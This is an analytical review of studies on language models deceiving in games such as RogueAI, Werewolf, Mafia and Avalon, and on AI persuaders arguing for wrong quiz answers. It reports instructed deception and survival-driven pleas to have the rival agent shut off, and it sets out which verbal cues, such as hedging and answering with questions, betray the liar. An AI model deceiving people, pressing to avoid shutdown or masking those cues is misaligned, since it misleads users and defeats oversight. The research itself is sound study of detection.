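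Both agents run on GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in 2025. Neither sees the other's conversation, and the program assigns their roles at random. The game involves licensed deception, meaning deception that the rules or the agent's instructions permit. The deceptive agent can still tell the truth whenever a lie would be risky or pointless.

### The riddle of the two guardians

In a well-known riddle, two guardians stand before two doors, one leading to safety and the other to danger. Both know which door is safe. One guardian always tells the truth and the other always lies, but a traveller doesn't know which is which and may ask only one question.

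The solution is to ask either guardian which door the other would call safe. Suppose the left-hand door is safe. The truthful guardian reports that the liar would name the right-hand door. The liar knows that the truthful guardian would name the left-hand door, lies about this, and also says the right-hand one. Both answers name the unsafe door, so the traveller takes the left-hand one.

This works because the answer always contains exactly one lie. If the second guardian can choose when to lie, they may truthfully answer "left", and the truthful guardian can no longer be sure what the other would say. Identifying the liar also becomes harder. In the original riddle, the traveller could ask a guardian, "Are you a tree frog?" A guardian who always lies has to say yes, but one who may lie can say no, just as an honest guardian would.

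Mathematicians have studied this harder problem in larger groups, where "knights" always tell the truth, "spies" answer as they please, and an interrogator asks people about one another. In *Searching for knights and spies*, Wildon (2014) assumes that knights outnumber spies, because otherwise even asking every permitted question may not establish anyone's identity. RogueAI has one of each, so if each agent blames the other, logic alone cannot settle which is lying.

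Spies who always tell the truth can force an interrogator to ask more questions. Wildon (2009), in *Knights, spies, games and ballot sequences*, considers an interrogator who asks everyone about each person in turn and accepts the majority view. Anyone who contradicts the majority must be a spy, so the interrogator can stop questioning them. Truthful spies never expose themselves this way, so the interrogator has to keep questioning them.

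A RogueAI player therefore has to work with probabilities. Under the updating rule, an answer helps only if one role is more likely than the other to give it.

### The cases and the agents' instructions

The festival trial used three fictional cases. In the first, the deceptive agent deliberately sent an insulting email from a science festival's official account while the truthful agent was doing routine checks.

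In the second case, somebody has stolen a university's bank passwords at 9:30 p.m. and bought parts for a small supercomputer. A malfunction at about 9:00 freed the deceptive agent from supervision, and a different malfunction shut down the truthful agent for about an hour from 9:20. In the third case, somebody has stolen secret research. Both agents claim to be Sentinel, an AI superhero, but one is a villain called Omnicron in disguise.

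The truthful agent can look evasive too. In the email case, it is instructed to mention the routine checks only if the player explicitly asks. In the bank case, it should disclose the shutdown, which embarrasses it, only to a player who asks about that period. Sentinel may hold back sensitive information. A player who takes reluctance as a sign of guilt could easily shut off the wrong agent.

Candussio and colleagues also told both agents that their survival depended on convincing the player to shut off the other one, and that they must never reveal their roles. Either agent therefore has a reason to say "I had nothing to do with it," so the player learns almost nothing from that claim. These instructions also make the results a poor guide to ordinary chatbots, which don't normally have to talk a user out of shutting them down.

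### Results of the festival trial

Visitors played in Italian on a shared computer, with no training beyond the rules. They started 467 sessions and completed 415. They shut off the deceptive agent in 235 of the completed sessions (56.6%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 61%, so players probably did better than guessing, but not by much.

That interval assumes the sessions were independent. People could replay a case with the roles reassigned, and Candussio and colleagues do not report how many different people played, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Returning players had also seen the correct answer to their previous session and may have learned from it.

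Truth bias cannot affect the score, because every player has to accuse exactly one of the two agents. In this kind of forced choice, sensitivity is:

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

The festival players' 56.6% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, the same as the average in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of people judging people. With that sensitivity and no bias, someone judging one message at a time would be right about 55% of the time. Comparing two speakers is easier than judging one, so the festival players' higher percentage doesn't mean that AI agents are easier to catch than human liars. The match with the meta-analysis may be partly luck, because the confidence interval for d′ runs from about 0.07 to 0.41.

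Players were right in 59.9% of the email sessions, 55.4% of the bank sessions and 46.7% of the superhero sessions. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the superhero case was harder because the deceptive agent kept up a false identity as well as lying about facts. Both agents were also instructed to speak calmly and kindly, which may have made them sound more alike. But differences this large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.14), and the superhero result is consistent with guessing.

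These percentages cover only 322 sessions. The other 93 have no identified case, and based on the overall total, players got about 62% of them right, a higher share than in any of the three cases. Assigning those sessions to the correct cases could noticeably change the comparison.

Asking more questions did not clearly help. Players asked 5.5 questions on average, and in the 39% of sessions that used all eight, accuracy was 56.4%, almost the same as overall. But players decided when to stop, so those who spotted a revealing answer early may have stopped while confused players kept going, which would hide any benefit from extra questions. Randomly assigning players different question limits would be a better test.

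### How players questioned the agents

After reading the transcripts, Candussio and colleagues picked out four strategies and checked how each related to success.

| Strategy | Share of sessions | Correct with it | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking both agents much the same questions | 64.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Accusing an agent directly | 37.1% | 50.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking about specific facts of the case | 42.9% | 52.8% | 59.5% |
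| Asking a hypothetical question, as in the riddle | 6.7% | 57.1% | 56.6% |

The first strategy was to ask both agents the same question. The questions put to the two agents had an average similarity score of 0.56 in sessions that players won and 0.52 in those they lost, a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.23). Asking the same question makes the answers easier to compare, but it cannot show which of two plausible alibis is false.

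Direct accusations were associated with the largest drop in accuracy. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who accused an agent had already made up their minds, and that the accusation gave the agent a chance to deny it convincingly. Players may instead have accused agents when they had no better ideas, in which case the accusations did no harm. The researchers report no significance test for this difference. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.06, which is weak evidence, especially because this was the largest of several differences and the researchers chose which strategies to compare after reading the transcripts.

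Fact-based questions had no obvious advantage, because both agents knew the public facts of the case and the player had no logs or witnesses to check their answers against. The 6.7-point difference is again compatible with chance. Even if it were real, it might be due to differences between the players who chose to ask such questions and those who didn't.

Only 28 sessions included a hypothetical question, too few to show whether it helped. There was little reason to expect it to help, because the deceptive agent could answer either way and neither agent was allowed to discuss the other's role.

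### The deceptive agent's verbal signs

Candussio and colleagues then compared 2,269 answers from agents in the two roles, counting words, question marks, ellipses and 19 Italian hedging expressions, such as *forse* ("perhaps") and *potrebbe* ("could"). (They also give a total of 1,876 turns, but only 2,269 fits the average of 5.5 questions per session.)

| Measure | Truthful agent | Deceptive agent |
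|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with at least one hedge | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Question marks per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Ellipses per answer | 0.004 | 0.024 |

The deceptive agent hedged more, wrote slightly less and asked three times as many questions back as the other agent. The difference in how often they used ellipses was not statistically significant. The other differences are somewhat less certain than the tests suggest, because the tests treated every answer as independent, although answers from the same session are related.

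These signs are harder to notice in a single session than in the averages. A player heard fewer than three answers from each agent on average. At the rates in the table, the deceptive agent would answer with a question about once per session, and the truthful agent about once every three sessions. A hedged answer was 1.8 times as likely to come from the deceptive agent, so hearing one would raise the chance that an agent was the deceptive one from 50% to about 64%. But 70% of the deceptive agent's answers contained no hedge.

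#### The classifier

Candussio and colleagues used these signs to train a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs several measurements to predict one of two outcomes. It compared the two agents in each session and predicted which was deceptive. They split the sessions into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The model was right 75.6% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than the players. Asking questions back was the strongest sign, followed by hedging.

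The classifier clearly detected a difference between the roles. It is less certain that it detected lying, because the deceptive agent's instructions did more than permit it to lie. In all three cases, they told the agent to "divert" when the player asked about its part in the crime. In the bank case, the agent was even supposed to divert a question about 9:00 p.m. without directly lying. Asking a question back, the strongest sign of deception, is an obvious way to divert, so it may show that the agent was following this instruction, whether or not it lied.

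The same problem affects lie detectors that examine a language model's internal activity. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that if false answers always come with one prompt and true answers with another, a detector may be responding to the prompt. When they placed true and false answers after the same prompt, many existing detectors failed. The RogueAI researchers could run a similar test by telling both agents to divert certain questions but allowing only one to lie. If the classifier's accuracy then fell to near 50%, it had mostly been detecting diversion.

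RogueAI's classifier was about as accurate as earlier classifiers of human lies, but it seems to have been worse at telling lies from truths, because it had the easier task of choosing between two agents. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 text classifiers and found an average accuracy of 74.4%, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths. If those classifiers judged one statement at a time without bias, 74.4% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3, while the 75.6% for RogueAI's classifier corresponds to about 1.0. The comparison is rough because that paper excluded lies by language models.

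Their analysis gives two reasons to expect lower accuracy outside this trial. First, classifiers scored up to 4.7 points lower on average when researchers tested them on a different dataset, and some earlier ones fell to chance when the subject changed. RogueAI's classifier was tested on new sessions, but always with the same three cases and instructions. Second, RogueAI labelled statements by the speaker's assigned role, without being able to verify each one. Studies that did this reported accuracies about 5.7 points higher than studies with verifiable statements.

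An extension called AutoRogueAI could provide a tougher test. In it, a language model writes a new case with the player's help and secretly chooses how the deceptive agent will mislead. A classifier that still worked on these cases would be detecting something more general than the patterns produced by three sets of instructions.

### Did players overlook the signs?

Candussio and colleagues think players concentrated on what the agents claimed and missed how they said it. The gap between 56.6% and 75.6% seems to support this, but the classifier had a large advantage because, before each test, it had learned from about 330 sessions in which the researchers had marked the deceptive agent. A first-time player had only the session in progress, and nobody had explained that it was suspicious for an agent to ask questions back. A player could just as reasonably have taken those questions as friendly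 interest.

*Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection Is Superior to Direct Deception Detection* argues that, in lie detection generally, signs of lying vary between speakers and situations. They can be useful with hindsight, but a judge can't know in advance which ones will work. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, also doubts that such signs help much in judging specific statements.

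In RogueAI, for example, always shutting off the agent that used fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of sessions, slightly more often than the players were. But the researchers tried this rule after finding that deceptive agents wrote less. A player who expected deceptive agents to write more would have done the opposite and been right only about 39% of the time.

Some evidence also suggests that people notice the right things. The meta-analysis *Why do lie-catchers fail?* found that people associate deception with ambivalence (a correlation of .49), which hedging may convey. It also found that the signs that make people suspicious overlap substantially with the signs liars show, and concluded that people do badly mainly because those signs are weak. That explanation fits RogueAI only in part, because the answers contained enough information for the classifier to do much better than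 the players. Still, the meta-analysis makes it less likely that players ignored hedging.

The researchers have both the answers and the verdicts, so they could settle much of this by training a second model on the same signs to predict which agent the player shut off, instead of which was deceptive. If players ignored style, the signs would not predict their choices. If players treated hedging and questions as evidence of deception but weighed them badly, the signs would predict their choices to some extent. If players found it charming when an agent asked questions back, they would tend to spare the agent that asked more. An overall accuracy of 56.6% is compatible with all three possibilities, and Candussio and colleagues do not report this analysis.

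Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, studied lie detection with a card game. Two people saw the same seven red and blue cards, and a computer secretly picked one for each of them. Each then reported the colour of their own card. Blue beat red, so a person with a red card had a reason to lie. A report of blue was most suspicious when nearly all the cards were red.

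In the first experiment, with 102 participants, people used the mix of cards to judge honesty. But they were also more suspicious of the other player when they had just lied themselves, even though their own lies did not help to predict whether the other player had lied. A model trained on the actual lies gave this no weight and had a d′ of 1.44, compared with 0.94 for the participants. Zheng and colleagues could identify this specific mistake because they measured how much weight people gave each clue. The RogueAI trial provides only a gap in accuracy, which doesn't show what people did wrong.

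Another approach is to tell people what to look for. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) ran nine studies on judging a statement only by how detailed it is. In two of them, with 338 people in total, judgements that could draw on any clue classified 50% to 52% of statements correctly, while ratings of detail alone classified 65% to 67% correctly. In another, interviewers judged anyone they scored at least six out of ten for detail to be truthful, and were right about 79% of the 44 people they interviewed.

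A follow-up to RogueAI could tell a random half of new players to shut off the agent that hedges more and asks more questions back. If those players did much better than the rest, that would show people can use these signs once they know about them. If they did no better, the signs might be too hard to track in a live conversation. Either result would apply mainly to this version of the game, because telling the deceptive agent never to answer with a question could remove the strongest sign. Newer models may also not show the same signs.

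Style and content also overlap. An agent that replies to "Where were you at nine?" with a question has not given an alibi, and a player who cares only about facts can notice that. The hedging count also mixes the two, because *potrebbe* counts as a hedge whether an agent is unsure of its own story or is suggesting that an outsider could have broken in. To test whether players missed stylistic cues in particular, the researchers would have to compare answers that make the same claims in different ways.

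### Verdicts on agents and belief in answers

Players made only one judgment per session, about which agent to shut off. Unlike the Diplomacy players, who marked individual messages as true or false, they did not judge each answer. A player may believe almost everything an agent says but shut it off because of one odd remark, or doubt both agents and shut off the one that seems worse. The 56.6% therefore does not measure how often players believed a lie or doubted a true statement.

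The researchers also label each answer by the agent's role, not by whether it is true. The verbal signs are therefore habits associated with a role, like those that Cui and colleagues found in Werewolf. These signs are not evidence that a hedged answer is more likely to be false than another answer from the same agent.

Many of the details are neither true nor false, because the researchers fixed only a few facts about each case and the agents had to improvise the rest. If the truthful agent in the email case says that its routine checks began with the spam filter, nothing in the case settles whether they did. The deceptive agent's invented alibi can contradict its instructions, which establish that it committed the crime, but its harmless background details are also neither true nor false.

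Players in the trial were also not asked whether an answer seemed like a clever thing for the agent to say, so the results cannot show whether that impression made them trust the agent more or less. To find out, a study would need a case with enough facts fixed in advance to check most answers. Players would have to rate each answer for both truth and strategic sense before learning the roles, and the study would need enough players and cases to estimate the two effects separately.

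## Human raters and AI judges of Werewolf and Mafia talk

Unlike the RogueAI trial, the November 2026 study by Cui and colleagues had human outsiders read one speech at a time and score how the speaker talked. The speeches came from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf that 12 language models played among themselves. Other researchers have replaced human readers with AI judges, which are language models that rate statements or guess roles. An AI judge can assess thousands of statements cheaply, but its verdicts are evidence about human belief only if people would have judged the statements the same way.

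### Ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers

The games produced 5,404 usable public speeches, of which Cui and colleagues compare only 1,394 by ordinary wolves with 1,791 by ordinary villagers. They leave out the villagers' special roles, such as the seer, and the "wolf king", a wolf who can shoot somebody on dying and who often poses as one of the special roles. A seer has inspections to report and an ordinary villager doesn't, so if these roles were included, a difference between the two sides might come from the players' jobs instead of their allegiance.

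They also ran a check that shows how much jobs matter. A simple text classifier told wolves from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it told the special roles on the villagers' side from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy. Those two groups are allies, so a program can score that high without detecting anything about deception. (Both figures are probably too high for new games, because speeches from one game could appear in both the training and the test data.)

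Even ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers differ in what they know and want, so a difference in their speech need not come from lying.

### Word counts

Cui and colleagues counted words in 12 dictionary categories and adjusted the results for speech length and the model that wrote the speech. The table shows eight of the categories.

| Category | Wolves minus villagers, hits per 100 words |
|---|---|
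| References to other players | +0.147 |
| Emotional intensification | +0.139 |
| Certainty | +0.074 |
| Uncertainty | +0.072 |
| Hedging | +0.059 |
| References to oneself | +0.036 |
| Defensiveness | −0.004 (not significant) |
| Aggression | −0.122 |

Wolves used more words of certainty and more words of uncertainty than villagers, so liars can't be described simply as sounding too sure or too vague. Wolves also hedged more, as the deceptive agent in RogueAI did, and used fewer aggressive words.

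The differences are small. Emotional intensification separates the two roles best, and on that measure wolves had about one more hit per 700 words than villagers. In a random pair of one wolf's speech and one villager's, the wolf's would score higher only about 57% of the time, counting ties as half.

That effect also depends on a single word, *tai* ("too"), which the dictionary counts as a sign of emotion. When the researchers removed it, the difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002. Removing any of the other 12 words in the category hardly changed the result. In one speech, a wolf calls two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence, not an emotional outburst. In another, *tai* is part of a phrase meaning "does not really support".

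To test whether the role itself changes how models talk, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager was about to speak. They had six models write the speech first as a villager, then as a wolf trying to sound like a villager. The wolf versions had 0.164 more certainty hits and 0.095 more emotion hits per 100 words, though the emotion effect again disappeared without *tai*. Aggression hardly changed, so the lower aggression of wolves in real games may come from something the instructions didn't reproduce, such as knowing who the other wolves are.

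### Ratings by three people

Three Chinese speakers who knew Werewolf then rated 392 of the speeches. They didn't know the player's role or which model wrote each speech. They used six scales from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), and the table gives the difference between the two roles after the same adjustments.

| Scale | What a 3 means | Wolves minus villagers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcompensation | Exaggerated, disproportionate defensive explanation | +0.417 | 0.27 to 0.56 |
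| Trust performance | The speech centres on being trustworthy, rational or loyal | +0.318 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| Self-reference | The speaker's own identity or stance dominates the defence | +0.256 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Emotional overload | Repeated, intense emotion dominates | +0.190 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Hollow appeals | The main argument is only loyalty, trust or shared identity | +0.077 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
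| Certainty projection | Absolute confidence despite uncertainty | −0.048 | −0.13 to 0.03 |

Human raters noticed differences that didn't show up in the dictionary-based word counts. The counts showed no difference in defensiveness, yet overcompensation, a kind of defensiveness, was the largest difference in the human ratings. The reverse happened with certainty, where wolves used more certainty words but didn't seem more overconfident to raters. Readers can judge whether a confident claim has support, which word counts don't measure. The two measures of emotion were almost unrelated (a correlation of .16).

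The raters agreed closely with one another on all six scales. Cui and colleagues had kept the four scales with clear differences from an original eight because two AI annotators' scores on them already differed between wolves and villagers, so these four are not a fair sample of the ways wolves might stand out.

More importantly for the study of belief, the raters scored the manner of a speech. They did not say whether it was true, whether they believed it or which role they thought the speaker had. A rater could give a speech a 3 for overcompensation and still think the speaker innocent, because a falsely accused villager has good reason to explain at length. Wolves may also have faced more accusations, in which case the difference would partly reflect what had been said to them. No scale covered whether a speech seemed strategically sound. Trust performance comes closest, but it covers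 attempts to look reliable, not whether those attempts were good moves.

### Rating whether talk fits play

In the AIWolf contests, teams enter programs that play Werewolf against each other, and people have judged the programs on something closer to strategic sense than to truthfulness. In the 2023 contest, human raters read the game logs and gave each program 1 to 5 points on five criteria (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2023, *AIWolfDial 2023*). One criterion was whether the program's votes, night attacks and inspections were consistent with what it had said.

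Most of the Japanese entries used ChatGPT, but the best score on this criterion, 3.80, went to *am*, which followed handwritten rules and announced its intended vote at the end of each day. The runner-up, with 3.55, was *sUper IL*, which chose its votes, attacks and inspections at random. In the game that Kano and colleagues analyse in detail, *sUper IL* repeatedly urged the others to vote against one player, but neither of its recorded votes was against that player.

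*sUper IL* also scored highest for natural expression, fit with the context and consistency. Its fluent talk may have made the raters think better of its play, or they may not have compared each vote with the talk before it. Luck could also have helped, since a random vote in a five-player game often looks deliberate. With only four raters, it is hard to say which mattered most. But if people can rate random play as coherent, a high rating for strategic sense may partly reflect style.

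Kano and colleagues note that the organisers did not use win rates that year, partly because an agent could win without any meaningful conversation. The same game is an example. On the second day only three players were left, and the werewolf, *am*, told the two villagers, "Wow, I'm a werewolf". One villager took this seriously and voted against *am*, but the other voted with *am*, which won.

The organisers later added other measures. In *AIWolfDial 2024*, Kano, Sahashi and colleagues (2024) reported win rates as well as human ratings, and still found talk that didn't match the play. The next contest added an AI judge. In *AIWolfDial 2025*, Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) found that conversations in a new 13-player version were less fluent and less sensitive to context than expected.

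Under the rules of the 2026 contest, set out in *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026), a lie or contradiction explicitly doesn't count against an agent if it is strategically justified and consistent with the agent's role. A judge has to know the speaker's role to apply this rule, and so assesses the lie from the liar's side. A villager who hears the same lie without knowing the role may find it much less sensible or much more convincing.

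The agent that Tanaka and colleagues built for the contest drafts several thoughts before it speaks, and a language model scores each from 1 to 5 for strategic sense. The criteria include whether saying it would help the team win and whether it would raise suspicion or contradict the agent's earlier statements. In one game, a player who claimed to be the seer had accused George, the werewolf. The highest-scoring thought, at 4.4, was to press another player to justify her trust in that claim, and George did so.

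People did not check these scores. Tanaka and colleagues had ten people watch game replays and rate the dialogue, but asked them to ignore the agents' strategy. The new agent averaged slightly higher than a simpler one on all six questions, but none of the differences were significant. Four people preferred the simpler agent, three preferred the new one and three had no preference.

### Guessing from a single message

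Cui and colleagues asked five language models to judge whether each of 480 speeches came from a wolf or a villager. Half were by ordinary wolves and half by ordinary villagers. With each speech, the judge saw four correctly labelled speeches from other games by the model that gave it, two as a wolf and two as a villager. The judges were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

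There is no human score to compare with these figures, because the three human raters read speeches from the same games but never guessed a role. The AI judges also had labelled examples, as did RogueAI's classifier but not RogueAI's players. Without these examples, the five judges scored between 52.9% and 60.8%.

*Looking Into The Past*, by Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), tested how accurately Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash could label 2,384 messages from the human Avalon games that Stepputtis and colleagues collected. The model's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5% when it could also read the conversation before each message. But 82% of the messages had the label "true", so a judge who called everything true would have been more accurate.

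Clay and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's success rates on true and deceptive messages, for which guessing gives 50%. It was 52.0% without the conversation and 52.5% with it. Together, the two kinds of accuracy give rough estimates of the hit and false-alarm rates. For GPT-oss, one of the Werewolf judges, accuracy and the share of wolves it identified give rough estimates of the same rates.

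| Judge | Extra information | Wolves or deceptive messages caught | Villagers or true messages wrongly marked | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss, Werewolf | None | 15% | 5% | 54.6% | 0.55 |
| GPT-oss, Werewolf | Labelled examples | 41% | 20% | 60.8% | 0.64 |
| Gemini, Avalon | None | 74% | 70% | 37.8% | 0.12 |
| Gemini, Avalon | Earlier conversation | 26% | 21% | 69.5% | 0.16 |

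In both cases, the extra information mostly changed how readily the judge made an accusation. GPT-oss became more likely to answer "wolf" and Gemini much less likely to answer "deceptive", but neither got much better at telling the two classes apart. Gemini's sensitivity was barely distinguishable from zero with or without the extra information.

The Avalon labels also leave out deception by good players, so if Gemini correctly flagged a misleading message from Merlin, that counted as an error. Clay and colleagues say they struggled to label the messages accurately themselves, but they report no human score, so it is unclear whether people would have beaten 52%.

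### The claim that models deceive better than people

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) also rely on an AI judge for their stronger conclusion that language models are better than people at deceiving in Mafia. They ran 35 games among copies of GPT-4o, with two mafia in each, and took 28 human games from an earlier study. GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named the two players it judged to be mafia.

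| Transcript up to | AI games: at least one mafia found | Human games: at least one mafia found |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% |
| All | 52% | 59% |

Kao and colleagues treat everything the mafia said as a lie and use the detector's failures to measure how well the mafia lied. They call the result consistent across days, but the order reverses on day 4, for which they had only nine AI games and eight human ones.

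The overall gap is weak evidence. The totals count each game up to four times, once per day. Even if all 198 partial transcripts came from separate games, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time. The human games also had slightly fewer players, which makes the mafia easier to find by luck. Random guesses would find at least one mafia member in 40% of the human games and 38% of the AI games. This difference accounts for about two-fifths of the gap.

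The AI transcripts were also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words per game, compared with about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues argue that length did not overwhelm the detector, because the detector did better when it could read more days of a game. But each extra day adds votes and a killing as well as more talk, and the detector's explanations often cited votes. The detector could have benefited from the added votes and killings and still had trouble with the wordiness of the AI players.

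The study didn't have people look for the mafia in either set of transcripts. In the human games, bystanders voted on who they thought the mafia were, but the study doesn't use those votes. The comparison therefore shows at most that GPT-4o's mafia were harder for GPT-4-Turbo to find than human mafia were. People might find the AI players easier to catch, for example because 110-word messages full of careful reasoning give a reader more to question, or they might stop reading messages that long.

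### Labels from the speakers themselves

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) has language models play eight-player games of Werewolf. Each speaker privately records whether its statement was deceptive and, if so, how, so not everything a werewolf says is counted as a lie. The other players then record whether they think the statement was deceptive. Researchers used much the same method with human Diplomacy players.

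Villagers have no secret role to protect, yet they called 107 of their own 150 statements deceptive (71%), nearly the same share as werewolves (56 of 74, or 76%). This is partly because the categories of deception include leaving out relevant information, which was the most common type. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that asking agents to assess their own honesty may change how they behave. Because the two rates are so close, these self-assessments probably don't identify lies in the ordinary sense.

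The listeners did poorly against these labels. By the counts in the results, they were right 57% of the time, although a listener who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time. Their sensitivity was about 0.3. They flagged as deceptive 51% of the statements that speakers called honest but only 40% of outright fabrications. They were also more suspicious of the seer and the doctor than of the werewolves.

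Even these figures need caution, because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract gives a total of 7,320 statements, with werewolves deceiving in 31% of their turns, while the results section covers 324 statements and gives a deception rate of 69.4% for all roles. According to the text, listeners caught fabrications more reliably than omissions, but the paper's own figures show the opposite. No people took part as speakers, listeners or checkers, so there are no human judgements to compare with the models'.

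### How an accusation changes a model's beliefs

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to measuring belief in a particular statement. The researchers collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspects or accuses another, taken from 200 Werewolf games between language models. They then put 40 versions of openly available models in the position of a villager who hears the message.

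The model first rates both the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then reads the message and reports how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3. Ann had to revise the same two judgments when Carlos vouched for David. Since an accusation is a claim that somebody is a wolf, the change in the accused's rating also directly measures how far the listener believes the claim.

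After a direct accusation by a villager, ratings of the accused player moved 0.98 points towards "wolf" on average. When the accuser was a wolf, they still moved 0.74 points. Accusers gained trust by accusing. Their own ratings moved 0.51 points towards "village" if they were villagers and 0.34 if they were wolves. Among the largest models, wolves gained almost no trust by accusing (0.08 points).

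How much the listener already trusted the accuser made a bigger difference. The next table shows what happened when the accuser was a wolf.

| Listener | Listener's view of the accuser | Change for the accused | Change for the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Trusted | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| Smallest models | Distrusted | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| Largest models | Distrusted | −0.12 | +0.47 |

The smallest models rated an accused player as more suspicious even when they had already judged the accuser to be a wolf, and they also rated that accuser as more trustworthy than before. The largest models responded more sensibly, treating the accusation as further evidence against the accuser and rating the accused as slightly less suspicious.

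Yang and colleagues also think models are too credulous towards accusers they trust, since an accusation from a trusted wolf shifted their views about as much as one from a trusted villager (0.96 and 0.94). That isn't clearly a mistake, because listeners can't see the accuser's role and should usually believe an accuser they have good reason to trust. The models' mistake may have been trusting the wolf in the first place. We would need to know how often trusted accusers in these games are right to judge whether a shift of 0.96 is too large.

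The scores may also depend on the procedure, because each model was shown its earlier rating when it reported the change and may have stayed close to it. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the study's lack of closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

Two of the researchers checked 150 of the messages by hand and agreed with the AI annotator on 144 (96%). They judged only whether a message was a suspicion or an accusation. No person reported how much a message changed their own beliefs, so the study can't show whether people give accusers the same undeserved credit.

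### The case for and against AI judges

AI judges have done well when compared directly with people. In the Werewolf study, Cui and colleagues compared one AI annotator's scores for manner with the average of three human raters' scores on 390 speeches. The correlations ranged from .67 for trust performance to .92 for hollow appeals. GPT-4.1 was also accurate when Rahimirad and colleagues had it check Avalon remarks against the record of the game. In both tasks, the AI had something fixed to judge against, either a written scale or a list of past events.

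AI judges also make some experiments practical. Yang and colleagues ran their whole study, including the games, in about three days on one workstation. Asking people to rate 1,224 accusations before and after reading them would take many participants, who would each have to follow a long game first. A model can also judge the same message twice, with one detail changed, without remembering the first time, which a person can't do.

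An AI judge that stands in for human listeners should give the answers people would give, including the wrong ones, whereas a lie detector should give correct answers. If people believe a certain kind of lie 80% of the time, an AI judge that catches it every time is useless for predicting whom the lie will fool. High accuracy is therefore no reason to use a model in place of people. Low accuracy isn't enough either, because the model and people can be wrong about different statements.

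The unstable thresholds are a more specific problem because a study of belief has to measure what share of statements people accept. Gemini wrongly marked about 70% of true Avalon messages as deceptive, but only 21% when the researchers added the earlier conversation. In Markowitz and Levine's experiment, changing the theory in the instructions had a similar effect. A researcher could get almost any level of belief from such a judge by rewording the prompt, and would need human answers to the same statements to choose the right wording.

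AI judges may also share tendencies with the agents they judge. OpenAI made both the players and the detector in the Mafia study, and four of the five judges in the Werewolf study come from the same model families as players in the games. A judge might detect patterns in a related model's statements that a person would miss, or rate its arguments as more natural than a person would.

The best models of late 2026 are far ahead of GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and may well catch more lies in the same transcripts. Unless people improve too, the newer models' judgments would then be less like those of human players.

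## Deceptive persuasion by AI in quizzes and simulated scams

People playing Diplomacy marked one in seven messages from the AI Cicero as a lie, and followed its suggestions about half as often as they followed suggestions from other people. But these players had reason to be suspicious, while most people who talk to an AI outside a game get no warning that it may lie.

Researchers have tested AI persuaders in a paid quiz, a week of texting with a stranger, and chats where people asked for advice. These settings differ from deception games, and from one another, in several ways that could affect whether people believe what they are told.

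| Setting | What listeners knew about deception | Did they know the speaker was an AI? | Cost of a wrong judgement | Rival speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy with Cicero | The rules allow lying | They knew an AI was playing, but not where | A worse position in the game | Five other players |
| RogueAI | One of the two agents may lie | Yes | Losing the game | The other agent |
| Quiz | The partner might not be helpful | They knew it might be one | Less money | None |
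| Texting | Nothing | No | Installing a harmless app | A second partner, but not on the same question |
| Advice chat | Nothing, unless warned during the chat | Yes | None | None |

Diplomacy players also agree to a game in which anyone may lie. In the quiz and the texting experiment, the researchers allowed the speaker to deceive, but the listener had not knowingly agreed to be deceived.

### Arguing for right and wrong answers

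Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people online. 888 of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. The other 354 each tried to persuade a quiz taker by live chat. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

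Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader and another 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The remaining 180 worked alone.

| | Claude | Human persuader | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a correct suggestion | 88.6% | 85.1% | |
| Followed an incorrect suggestion | 45.7% | 35.4% | |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
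| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than people in both directions, and its lead was larger when it argued for wrong answers. (With only two options, following a correct suggestion should be the same as answering correctly, so the gap between 88.6% and 82.4% is odd. It may come from the forecasts, whose true answers nobody knew at the time.)

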